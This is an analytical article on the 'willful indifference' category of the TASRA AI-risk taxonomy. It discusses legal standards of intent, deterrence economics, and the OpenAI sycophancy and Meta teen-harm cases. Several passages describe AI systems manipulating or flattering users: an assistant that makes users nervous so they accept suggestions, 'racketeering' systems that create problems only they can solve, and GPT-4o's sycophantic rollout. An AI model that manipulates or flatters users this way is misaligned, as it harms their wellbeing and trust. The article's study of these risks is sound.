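# Willful indifference in the TASRA taxonomy: AI harms foreseen and accepted for profit

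## What the category covers and how the taxonomy reaches it

Willful indifference is a category of harm from artificial intelligence (AI). It covers cases in which the makers of an AI product expect it to do widespread harm and do not want that harm, but let it happen because the product brings them profit or influence. Critch and Russell (2023) introduced it as the fourth of six types of risk in *TASRA: A Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI*.

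Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell wrote TASRA at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. It appeared in June 2023, a few weeks after leading scientists and AI executives signed a public statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Most technical papers on dangers of that size dealt with a single advanced system pursuing goals that its makers did not intend (a "misaligned" system). Critch and Russell thought this was too narrow, because misinformation or election interference can also come from many systems interacting, or from people misusing a system that works as designed. They wanted a taxonomy that covered all of these cases. They use "societal-scale harm" to mean harm to a whole society, and also harm to individuals and groups once it is widespread enough.

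### The decision tree

The taxonomy's method, fault tree analysis, comes from safety engineering. Engineers start from the outcome they want to avoid and repeatedly divide the possible circumstances with yes-or-no tests, such as whether a given part is working. If the answers at each split leave nothing out, the endpoints together cover every possible case. Critch and Russell start from the condition that AI has caused harm at a societal scale, and their tests concern the people who made the AI. They acknowledge that a taxonomy can be exhaustive but useless, as one based on whether the day of the month is a prime number would be. They chose accountability (whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately) because it bears on where to look for new risks and which policies might work.

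There are five questions.

1. Is there a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". The paper's example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes.
2. Did these creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected", as with a lab leak or a surprisingly addictive open-source product.
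3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected". One of the paper's stories concerns an email assistant that learns to make its users nervous, because nervous users accept more of its suggestions.
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, willful indifference. Pollution, resource depletion, mental illness, misinformation and injustice are the harms that Critch and Russell list here.
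5. Are the creators primarily state actors? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponization; if so, Type 6, state weaponization.

The taxonomy classifies a harm as Type 4 if the answer to three questions is yes and the answer to a fourth is no. The first three are whether a particular person or group made the technology, whether they expected it to have a major effect, and whether they expected it to be dangerous. The fourth is whether they wanted the damage.

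Suppose a company releases a companion chatbot, twenty million people use it, and a large share of them gradually stop seeing their friends. How the taxonomy classifies this harm depends on what the company expected and wanted. It is Type 2 if the company thought a few thousand hobbyists would download the bot. It is Type 3 if the company expected millions of users and believed, based on an honest trial, that the bot would relieve loneliness. It is Type 4 if the trial showed heavy users withdrawing from other people and the company launched anyway, because heavy users are the ones who pay. It is Type 5 if the company wanted people cut off from their friends so that it could defraud them more easily.

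Users cannot observe any difference between these four cases, so the evidence has to come from inside the company, in records such as trial results, emails and launch meeting minutes. A case can also change type without any change to the code. The chatbot that was "worse than expected" in January becomes a case of willful indifference by June if the company has since read its own data and left the product alone. Critch and Russell do not say at what point in time their questions apply, but their text suggests that cases often become willful indifference this way, since they describe employees who notice a Type 2 or Type 3 problem at a company that already profits greatly from its strategy.

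### What the creators have to know

Critch and Russell describe the indifferent creator in three ways. In the figure that contains the tree, creators willfully allow a harm as the side effect of a primary goal. The section on Type 4 opens with creators who are "unconcerned about its moral consequences". A little further on, Critch and Russell worry that morally indifferent creators will "look the other way". The paper thus uses one name for a belief that harm is likely, an attitude that it doesn't matter, and a practice of not looking.

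A company can foresee harm without being indifferent to it. It may be troubled by the harm, spend money on reducing it, and still sell the product because it thinks the benefits are larger or because a rival would otherwise sell something worse. AI developers who publicly expect a risk of catastrophe from their own field are the obvious example. The decision tree puts them in Type 4 if the harm comes, though "indifferent" may be quite the wrong word for them. The opposite case is more awkward for the taxonomy. A company that cares so little that it never asks whether its product hurts anyone does not expect harm, so the answer to the third question is no. The tree therefore puts the most indifferent creators in Type 3, alongside well-meaning ones who were unlucky.

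Criminal lawyers have long worked on these distinctions. Section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for US states, contains a standard list of them. The right-hand column below gives one interpretation of how TASRA's questions correspond to that list, for harms with a unified creator.

| State of mind | Meaning, for a harmful result | TASRA type |
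|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | 5 or 6 |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | 4 |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | 4 |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | 2 or 3 |

Type 4 thus covers two states of mind that the law often punishes differently, because the third question is about a "substantial risk", which can be much less than certainty. A developer who saw a one-in-ten chance of serious harm, went ahead and caused it is in the same category as one who knew it would happen. Recklessness in law also requires the risk to be *unjustifiable*, so a surgeon who attempts a dangerous but necessary operation is not reckless. Critch and Russell do not ask about justification, so Type 4 includes products that do great good along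 with some foreseen harm as well as those that do hardly any good. The name "willful indifference" suggests guilt, but the four answers that place a harm in this category do not establish it.

The category's name combines terms associated with both knowledge and recklessness. Under the Code, acting knowingly is normally enough for acting "wilfully". The Code's definition of murder uses "indifference" to mark the most serious kind of recklessness, killing in circumstances that show "extreme indifference to the value of human life".

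When a company avoids finding out about a harm, lawyers call it willful blindness. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless the person actually believes that it does not. The US Supreme Court gave a fuller test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A maker of deep fryers had copied a competitor's fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patent problems without telling him about the copying. The Court held that this counted as knowledge.

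Borrowing that rule would solve much of the problem with the third question. If creators "expect" whatever they strongly suspect and have taken steps not to confirm, then a company that cancels its own study of harm to users falls under Type 4, where it seems to belong. The paper's example arguably needs this reading, since the employees of its fictional X-corp complain of inadequate checks on whether the product benefits users, which is some way short of expecting harm. The rule would not cover a company that had never considered the possibility of harm. It also concerns facts that already exist, so it fits a product on the market better than one about to launch.

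It is also unclear whose expectation counts. The tree requires a unified group, but a company can be unified enough to be accountable while its data scientists know something that its chief executive does not. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *Law of Risky Agents*, point out that the law has long had to regulate partnerships and corporations that lack a single human intention, or lack intentions altogether, and that it sometimes does so by ascribing an intention to the entity. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, go further, arguing that findings of intent in contract, tort, corporate and criminal law were never plain reports of inner mental states, and that courts routinely infer or impute intent to allocate blame and manage risk. Both works are mainly about how the law should treat AI programs, but the point also applies to the companies that make them. Deciding whether "the creators"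 expected harm partly means deciding whose knowledge to attribute to the firm. TASRA has no rule for this, so two careful people could read the same internal emails and choose different types.

### A type of harm or a condition that worsens others

According to TASRA, creators' lack of concern makes all the harms in its earlier sections (Types 1 to 3) more likely. This causal claim is an odd way to introduce a separate type, because if each harm has exactly one place in the tree, a "worse than expected" harm cannot also be a case of willful indifference.

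Grey and Segerie (2025) built their scheme on the causal claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety. They sort risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. They list indifference separately as one of several "risk amplifiers", which make every kind of risk more likely and more severe. The others are race dynamics, accidents, collective action problems and unpredictability. They define indifference as companies knowingly accepting risks to protect their market position or revenue. In the cases they cite from other industries, the company began with good intentions, learned of the harm and carried on, as in the chatbot example between January and June.

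This view has some merit. If the chatbot learned to isolate people because isolated people used it more, the mechanism is misalignment, which could arise just as well in a conscientious firm. Indifference then explains only why nobody fixed it. But the three causes leave a gap. Misuse, as Grey and Segerie define it, requires people who deploy AI in order to cause harm. Misalignment arises despite good intentions, and systemic risks come from interactions in which responsibility is spread over many actors. One identifiable company that foresees a harm and sells the product anyway does not fit well into any of these categories. Other schemes have a similar problem. The literature review in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) mentions *TASRA* near a scheme with four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Accepting a known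 side effect is hard to call a mistake, and it is not misuse in the usual sense.

Most of the confusion goes away if we distinguish indifference, a maker's attitude, from "willful indifference", a type of harm. An indifferent company will test less before launch, and so will run into more surprises of Types 2 and 3. Willful indifference covers harms that somebody foresaw and allowed, which even a maker who is far from indifferent can cause.

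Keeping Type 4 as a separate category also has a practical benefit. Much of what Critch and Russell propose for Types 2 and 3 would help creators foresee harm or notice it sooner, such as building systems that predict their own impact, or considering whether people benefit from a product as well as how much they use it. A Type 4 creator already knows about the harm, so another warning changes little. Classifying such cases as misalignment would encourage people to respond with more warnings.

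### Indifference before and after TASRA

An earlier version of the category appears in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which was concerned only with human extinction, and in particular with AI that would transform the world in a way that people could neither stop nor survive. Like TASRA, ARCHES used an exhaustive decision tree about the developers. Its first four types cover cases where no single team was responsible (Type 1a), the team failed to recognise that the system would become unstoppable (1b) or that it was misaligned (1c), or someone or something deployed the system against the team's wishes (1d). The remaining type, 1e, is voluntary deployment, for which ARCHES gave three possible motives: indifference, malice and confusion.

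The first three questions closely resemble TASRA's, and malice corresponds roughly to the two weaponization types. TASRA has no separate category for confusion, in which a person or an AI system has talked developers into it with bad moral arguments. Such developers would now be Type 4 if they expected the risk and meant no harm.

Indifference changed the most. In 2020 the indifferent were people "unconcerned with the preservation of the human species", who pursue values that lead to extinction as an inevitable side effect. Critch and Krueger called everyone in Type 1e misguided, and their remedy was to keep powerful AI away from such people. In 2023 the indifferent party is an ordinary profitable company with customers and with employees who object. Nobody can keep a technology away from the company that invents it, so the remedy has to be different. TASRA still uses the word "unconcerned",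 now for a company, which may explain the mismatch between its figure and its text.

Two years later, Critch used a different criterion. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies scenarios in which all or almost all humans die, first by whether the killing was intended. It then divides the intentional cases by whether states, institutions, individuals or AI itself held the intent. The classification does not consider what anyone expected. In the unintentional scenario, robots take over work and politics, solar panels replace farmland because powering machines earns more than growing crops, and most people starve. Many accept this as an inevitable side effect of industrial progress.

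By TASRA's tree that story would be Type 1, because no single group built the robot economy. But suppose a single company foresaw the end of humanity as a by-product of its business and carried on. That would count as "unintentional" under the 2025 rule and as willful indifference in TASRA. Criminal law is closer to TASRA here, since the Model Penal Code treats killing knowingly as murder, just like killing on purpose. Critch and Tsimerman do borrow the doctrine of transferred intent from homicide law, so that an attacker who means to kill some people and ends up killing nearly everyone has committed an intentional omnicide. Their rule therefore counts billions of deaths as intentional if the attacker meant to kill only a few people, but not if someone was nearly certain of causing those deaths as a by-product.

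*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the largest catalogue of such taxonomies, uses the opposite definition of intent. The MIT-led project, which had collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks by March 2026, classes a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal and as unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. This definition puts Type 4 harms in the same class as terrorist attacks, as both human and intentional.

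The AI Incident Database, a public collection of real cases, uses a provisional version of the same scheme, in which unintentional risks also "reflect unintended consequences". A side effect that a company foresaw but did not want is both expected and unintended, so it could be labelled either intentional or unintentional. Automatic classification has labelled 416 incidents in the database intentional and 560 unintentional, but these totals can't be used to work out how many of the harms a company foresaw.

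## Why a company continues with a harm it knows about

Critch and Russell illustrate Type 4 with one fictional case, "Harmful A/B Testing". An A/B test shows different versions of a product to different users and compares how they behave. In the story, a technology company called X-corp has automated these tests. Its software keeps trying new parameter values to expand the user base, and it learns that X-corp gains users when existing users create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve.

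The paper doesn't describe these problems, so the example here is hypothetical. Suppose X-corp tests a version of its office messaging app that shows people how long each colleague takes to reply. Managers start complaining about slow repliers, who install the app to answer faster, and soon everyone in the office is paying attention to reply times. The software running the test counts a dozen new accounts and keeps the feature. The first failure is in the measurement, because the test doesn't record whether anyone is better off.

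Critch and Russell call this mechanism "racketeering" when they discuss Type 3. A system rewarded for engagement may learn to create new problems for its users, because they will then rely on it more. In their story "The Corrupt Mediator", negotiation software settles small disputes for government staff while making the agreements between governments so complex that nobody can manage them without it. No one designs the harm in either story. X-corp's case therefore begins as Type 3 and, like the companion chatbot's, becomes Type 4 once the company knows about the harm and continues anyway.

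Some X-corp employees complain that the company lacks adequate checks on whether its testing benefits users. They have no power to order a change, and those who do never find it a convenient time to alter a profitable strategy. One employee manages to bring in an outside non-profit to audit the company, but the auditors can't make sense of the testing system and find no conclusive evidence of wrongdoing. No regulation requires the system to be intelligible, and opponents of the audit argue that no existing technology could make it so. Although the auditors could not tell whether X-corp was harming its users, people treat the result as a finding of no fault, and X-corp continues to grow and do harm.

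Critch and Russell think reform may be quite difficult at a company that is already profiting greatly, unless there is some chance of exposure or outside intervention. They don't discuss how large that chance would need to be.

### A formula for the decision

Economists have tools for this question. Arthur Pigou argued in the 1920s that businesses do too much of whatever imposes costs on other people, since they don't pay those costs. Economists now call such costs externalities. In 1968 Gary Becker modelled offenders as people who weigh what they gain from an offence against the likelihood and size of the punishment. The formula below combines these two ideas and does not come from TASRA. It uses five quantities:

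- *C* is the profit that the company would lose by fixing the product.
- *H* is the harm to other people that the fix would prevent, in money.
- *p* is the chance that someone holds the company to account.
- *F* is the penalty if that happens.
- *a* is the weight that the company gives to harm suffered by others, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as its own losses).

The company continues if *C* > *pF* + *aH*. This makes society worse off if *H* > *C*, assuming the lost profit is the only cost of the fix.

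Suppose that fixing the product would cost X-corp $200 million in profit and prevent $1 billion of harm. If X-corp doesn't fix it, the company has a 10% chance of paying a $1 billion penalty, so the expected penalty is $100 million. If X-corp gives no weight to harm suffered by others, it expects to be $100 million better off by continuing, while society as a whole is $800 million worse off.

X-corp would fix the product if the chance of being held to account rose above 20%, if the penalty rose above $2 billion, or if *a* rose above 0.1, the level at which it cares about a dollar of harm to someone else as much as ten cents of its own money. At these numbers, only a very indifferent company would continue. The penalty would have to equal the harm divided by the chance of paying, or $10 billion here, to make a company with no concern for others treat the whole harm as its own cost.

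Fines of that size run into what economists call the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident with a $100,000 liability just like one with a $30,000 liability, because they can't pay more than they have. If X-corp has assets of $1.5 billion, a fine of $2 billion or $200 billion deters it no more than a fine of $1.5 billion. The largest expected penalty is $150 million, less than the $200 million cost of the fix. X-corp would make the fix only if its chance of paying rose above about 13%, with the fine at its effective maximum, or if it had some concern for the victims.

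Shavell showed that this distorts decisions about whether to take up a dangerous activity and how much care to take once it is under way. His example of the first is an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. For an AI company, the two decisions are roughly whether to release a product and how thoroughly to test it. Care is distorted less under a negligence rule, where a company that takes proper care owes nothing, than under strict liability, where it pays for any accident it causes. The formula above is closer to a negligence rule, because it assumes that X-corp escapes the penalty entirely by fixing the product.

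Insurance only partly solves this problem. Someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay, so they may well not buy it. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers requiring companies to have enough assets or insurance before they start operating, but this may also keep out some poorer companies that ought to operate.

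### DuPont's decision in 1984

Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, applied a similar formula to a real decision, using internal documents disclosed in lawsuits. For six decades DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon, and released much of it around a plant in West Virginia. By the early 1980s its scientists knew that PFOA was toxic and accumulated in human blood. In 1984 the company found it in the local tap water, and executives met to choose between giving up PFOA, incinerating the waste, and carrying on as before. They understood that their medical and legal departments wanted to stop using PFOA. DuPont chose to carry on, and then more than doubled production.

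The incinerator would have cost DuPont about $19 million over its lifetime, in 1984 money. Shapira and Zingales put the harm at $369 million or more, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people living nearby. DuPont eventually paid over $1.1 billion in fines, settlements and health monitoring, but nearly all of it more than twenty years later. At 1984 interest rates, a dollar due in 2017 was worth about five cents, and all the payments together were worth about $100 million. Even executives who foresaw every payment would have expected polluting to make money for shareholders if they thought the chance of being caught was below 19%.

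Shapira and Zingales find it hard to imagine that the executives put the chance any higher, and they offer two kinds of evidence. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency let companies report chemical risks late without full penalties. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined, so a great deal had gone unreported. They also point to how DuPont was caught. A farming family whose cattle had died happened to find a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, and he spotted a single passing reference to the substance among tens of thousands of pages. This second argument is weaker, because almost any discovery looks unlikely when someone retraces the exact path that led to it, and DuPont might have been caught another way.

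The case adds two complications to the formula. First, the penalty may be delayed. If X-corp expected to pay its $1 billion only after ten years, and discounted future money at 10% a year, the penalty would be worth about $386 million today, and the chance of paying would have to exceed 52%, rather than 20%, to change the decision. Second, the penalty affects the chance of being caught. Shapira and Zingales warn that harsher sanctions may give companies more reason to suppress information. DuPont had an in-house lawyer run workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA. If doubling X-corp's fine led it to hide its test results well enough to halve the chance of being caught, the expected penalty would not change.

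DuPont is an imperfect example of willful indifference, however. The documents show uncertainty about how bad the effects were and repeated decisions not to find out, but they don't clearly show that senior managers consciously decided to harm anyone. We also can't infer from a single case how common such decisions are, and Shapira and Zingales make no claim about that. They chose DuPont because it was a respected company with a reputation for long-term thinking, the kind of company least likely to do this according to theories of deterrence.

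### Reputation, customers and staff

Many economists doubt that profitable harm is common. In a 2022 survey that Shapira and Zingales cite, 47% of leading financial economists rejected the idea that maximising profit creates significant costs for others, and 30% accepted it. One reason for doubt is that a company known for hurting people can lose customers, staff and business partners even if no court gets involved.

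Reputational damage is the easiest of these to add to the formula, as part of the penalty. Shapira and Zingales conclude that it deters companies when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not when harm is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. By the time the press covered PFOA, the managers of the 1980s had died, retired or otherwise escaped mention. A chatbot that tells a named teenager how to hurt himself could damage its maker's reputation within days. X-corp's harm is much harder to report because it consists of millions of people having slightly worse relationships than they otherwise would, for reasons that even an auditor can't establish.

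Customers who leave because of a harm affect *C* instead. If users can tell that a product is bad for them and can easily switch, the harm is already costing the company money, and fixing it might even raise profits. Companies probably fix many harms for this reason, without pressure from regulators. The incentive is weaker if the victims aren't customers, as with DuPont's neighbours, or if users don't connect the harm with the product. X-corp's users would also find it hard to leave, because they would lose the only tool that solves the problems other users cause them.

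Staff may know about a harm long before customers or the public do, so the threat of resignations can work even when the chance of public exposure is close to zero, especially if the people who object are hard to replace. But if they resign and the company survives, it has lost the employees who cared most. Their departure lowers the value of *a* among the remaining staff and leaves fewer people who might ask for an audit.

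### What competition adds

Competition can either discourage a company from continuing a known harm or encourage it. Where customers can judge safety, they can switch to a rival's safer product, and the harmful product loses money. Grey and Segerie think that AI customers struggle to judge safety and may put performance first. In that case, competition makes fixing a product more expensive, because a company that fixes its product loses users to rivals that don't.

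Suppose X-corp has one rival with an equally harmful product. A company that fixes its product loses $50 million because people use it less. If only one company does so, it also loses $300 million of profit to the other. Fixing the product therefore costs X-corp $350 million whatever the rival does, because X-corp also either loses $300 million to a rival that continues or gives up the chance to take $300 million from a rival that has stopped. With a $1 billion penalty, the chance of having to pay would need to exceed 35% to change X-corp's decision. If both companies fixed their products, no users would move between them. Each would lose $50 million but avoid an expected penalty of $100 million, so both would be better off than if neither did.

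*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes AI development as this kind of collective action problem. Competition can give each company more reason to develop quickly and so less reason to develop responsibly. Drug companies also compete to be first to market, but they rarely compete by cutting safety. Grey and Segerie, who draw on this work, attribute the difference to strict approval rules, heavy liability, and doctors and patients who prefer medicines with a proven record. In the formula, these conditions raise *p* and *F* and lower *C* for all competitors at once.

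### Incentives or attitudes

The calculations so far have mostly set *a* at zero, which assumes that the people in a company give no weight to other people's losses. Without a rival, X-corp would stop if it valued those losses at ten cents on the dollar, but with the rival it would need to value them at 25 cents. Competition therefore raises how much a company must care before it stops, and companies that care enough to stop may shrink as a result. In TASRA's "Production Web" story, companies that insist on keeping human workers at the centre of their operations quickly fall behind fully automated competitors. If real markets work like this, incentives will partly determine whose attitudes have influence.

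Critch (2024) later gave attitudes a much larger role in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He argued that humanity could die out even after learning to make AI obey instructions. Industries that machines need, such as mining, construction and manufacturing, would grow, while those that serve only people, such as healthcare and farming, would shrink. He called this process "industrial dehumanization" and thought it would happen because a minority of people foresee and accept it. He named their attitude "successionism", the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humans within our lifetimes.

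Critch traced successionism to several sources, some of them close to ordinary willful indifference. He compared people who put their own goals ahead of humanity's survival to tobacco companies that get rich by making others sick, and people who think only about the short term to oil executives who do nothing about global warming. Other successionists would see human extinction as good, because they think that humanity deserves to go or that AI systems are its children. Building AI to cause extinction would fall under Type 5 or 6.

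Attitudes also matter more as the harm gets larger. Nobody can collect a fine after human extinction, so *pF* is zero for any penalty that would come afterwards. This is the most extreme case of the judgment-proof problem. The executives would die too, which gives even a selfish person a strong reason to stop. They would continue only if they didn't believe extinction would happen, didn't expect to live to see it, or didn't mind it.

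Critch gave estimates based on his personal judgement. He put the chance of human extinction at about 85%. He attributed 35 percentage points of this to losing control of one of the first artificial general intelligences (systems that can do most of what human minds can), and 50 to a gradual surrender of the economy in the years that follow. He expected 1% to 10% of people to tolerate that surrender. He also thought that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He formed this impression from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, who were not a random sample. People who tell a colleague that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive also might not run a company on that basis.

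His proposed remedy was to build businesses that grow by helping people, particularly in healthcare, where he had co-founded a company. In such a business, harming customers should reduce profits, so *C* would be small or negative. Commenters on the post doubted that this would scale. One asked how people could keep the rules in their favour without the economic, political or military power to enforce them. Critch replied that humans must keep some of that power almost by definition, and gave them about a 15% chance of doing so. Another commenter expected industries run by AI to take so many resources that none would be left for the human ones. A third wrote that the post never made a full case for its theory of change.

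In the comment most relevant to willful indifference, the writer argued that most economic and political power now belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction but disagree about whether it is coming and which policies would prevent it. If that is right, most people contributing to the danger do not expect the harm, and TASRA would not count them as willfully indifferent. Warnings could then do a lot of good, though they do little for a company like X-corp that already knows about the harm.

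## How real companies compare with the paper's story

X-corp is fictional, so Critch and Russell can state exactly what its people knew. Outsiders have to infer what people at a real company knew from leaked documents, testimony and official statements, most of which come from people with something to gain or lose. To place a real case in the taxonomy, we need to know what the decision-makers knew, when they knew it and what they did next.

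### OpenAI and the flattering chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Its engineers built many candidate versions and A/B tested a handful. Users preferred the answers from the winner, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back every day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed these events for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, using interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

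The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it prolonged conversations too readily and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy, meaning a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI released HH anyway, finishing the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users began mocking it immediately, and on Monday the company started to withdraw it.

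OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, agrees with most of this. It admits that managers wrongly put good test results ahead of testers' subjective doubts. But it also says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, where some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be true, since a team can discuss a problem on Slack without raising it formally before a launch, but they give different impressions of what the decision-makers had been told. OpenAI had a reason to make the mistake look innocent, and the newspaper didn't name its sources for the Slack channel.

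On either account, the release looks like Type 3 ("worse than expected"). The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. That suggests carelessness more than foresight. Unlike X-corp's harm, this one was easy to expose, because anyone could post a screenshot of a sycophantic reply, such as ChatGPT's praise for a "soggy cereal cafe".

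OpenAI's next step is harder to classify. It went back to GG, a version from late March that it described in its post-mortem as "more balanced". Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further and lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until August, when the less flattering GPT-5 replaced it.

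The case for calling this period Type 4 starts with what OpenAI's leaders already knew. In March, Altman had asked colleagues to look into strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no human had. OpenAI had also worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. On 2 May, the company publicly acknowledged that sycophantic behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It then kept a version that Altman had called sycophantic, because that version was better at other things.

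This reading is open to doubt. The study didn't show that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may use chatbots more. "Annoying" describes a nuisance, and companies normally go back to the previous version after a bad release. OpenAI also wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it didn't know how common the problem was. Meanwhile, its staff were working on sycophancy tests and a safer model. These facts don't fit I-don't-care indifference well, but the decision tree's only test is whether the company expected a substantial risk, and by May it arguably did.

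Some people at OpenAI had seen the danger by 2020, when staff argued over Replika, an app that used the company's technology to provide chatbot friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, later said that some harm to users from chatbots designed to keep them coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". TASRA has no rule for deciding whether her knowledge in 2020 counts as the company's knowledge in 2025.

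The size of the harm is uncertain too. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from this count how many such crises there were in total, or how many would have happened without the chatbot. Few of these crises can be due to HH, since it was available for only a few days. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents sued OpenAI, died about two weeks before HH was released.

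In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. He told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In terms of the earlier formula, the fix had a real cost. But a growth target doesn't show that anyone accepted harm to reach it. Altman said that month that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now let ChatGPT be friendlier. This would be a clear case of Type 4 only with evidence that managers didn't believe the problems had been mitigated.

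Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits in California by 1 December 2026. The families were still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*. Florida sued in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The states also allege that it used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to manipulate users and increase engagement. This second allegation is much closer to willful indifference than the first, which might succeed without proof that anyone at OpenAI expected people to get hurt.

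### Meta's research on teenagers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has faced the same questions for longer and has already been through several trials. Its products belong in the comparison because TASRA covers algorithms broadly, including those that choose what people see on social media.

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook research leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. According to the best-known slide, from 2019, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The researchers had surveyed teenagers in the United States and Britain and interviewed 40 of them in more depth. They asked only teenagers who reported a problem whether Instagram made it better or worse, so the figure meant one in three of the girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Facebook replied that on 11 of 12 issues, including loneliness and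 anxiety but not body image, girls who were struggling said more often that Instagram helped than that it made things worse.

This research is weak evidence that Instagram caused harm, because it had no comparison group and people often can't tell what is making them unhappy. It is better evidence of what the company had reason to expect, since its own researchers had told it that a vulnerable group reported getting worse. Meta's reply about the other 11 issues is not relevant to Type 4, because a product can fit that type even if it does more good than harm.

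In a court filing unsealed in November 2025, plaintiffs make the more serious allegation that Meta ended a study and kept the results to itself after finding evidence against its product. They say the 2020 study, called Project Mercury and run with the survey company Nielsen, found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta told Reuters that it stopped the study because the method was flawed. One possible flaw is that participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have reported the benefits they expected. If the plaintiffs are right about the motive, cancelling the study is the kind of act that would count as knowledge under the rule on willful blindness.

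Jurors in Los Angeles saw other documents in early 2026. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) quotes one of them: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although its minimum age was 13. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that safety had always been a priority and asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. Critch and Russell reject that inference in their discussion of Type 3, pointing out that people can use a technology frequently without benefiting from it.

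Testimony from Meta staff is mixed. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, told a federal jury that Meta consistently put profit before safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). In a Tennessee trial, the executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm said that protecting children also protects profits (Law360, *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*). Another executive told the same jury that she couldn't "rule out" addiction but had seen evidence only of "problematic use" (Law360, *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*).

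The table lists what the courts decided in 2026, along with two cases that ended before any decision.

| Date | Court | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico, jury | Did Meta mislead consumers about safety, and did it willfully commit an unconscionable trade practice? | Yes; $375 million penalty |
| 25 March | Los Angeles, jury | Did negligence by Meta and YouTube harm one young woman, and did they act with malice, oppression or fraud? | Yes; $6 million, 70% of it from Meta |
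| 6 August | New Mexico, judge | Did Meta create a public nuisance? | Yes; $567 million and changes to its platforms |
| 26 August | Oakland, federal jury trial | No verdict | Settlement with 47 states, about $17 billion |
| 30 October | Los Angeles, second trial | No verdict | Settlement with a teenage plaintiff |

Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, reported that the Los Angeles jury found the companies "knew" their platforms were dangerous or likely to be dangerous for minors. But the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) asked whether Meta knew "or should it reasonably have known", so the jury could have answered yes even if Meta had no idea. That answer would fit Type 3 as well as Type 4.

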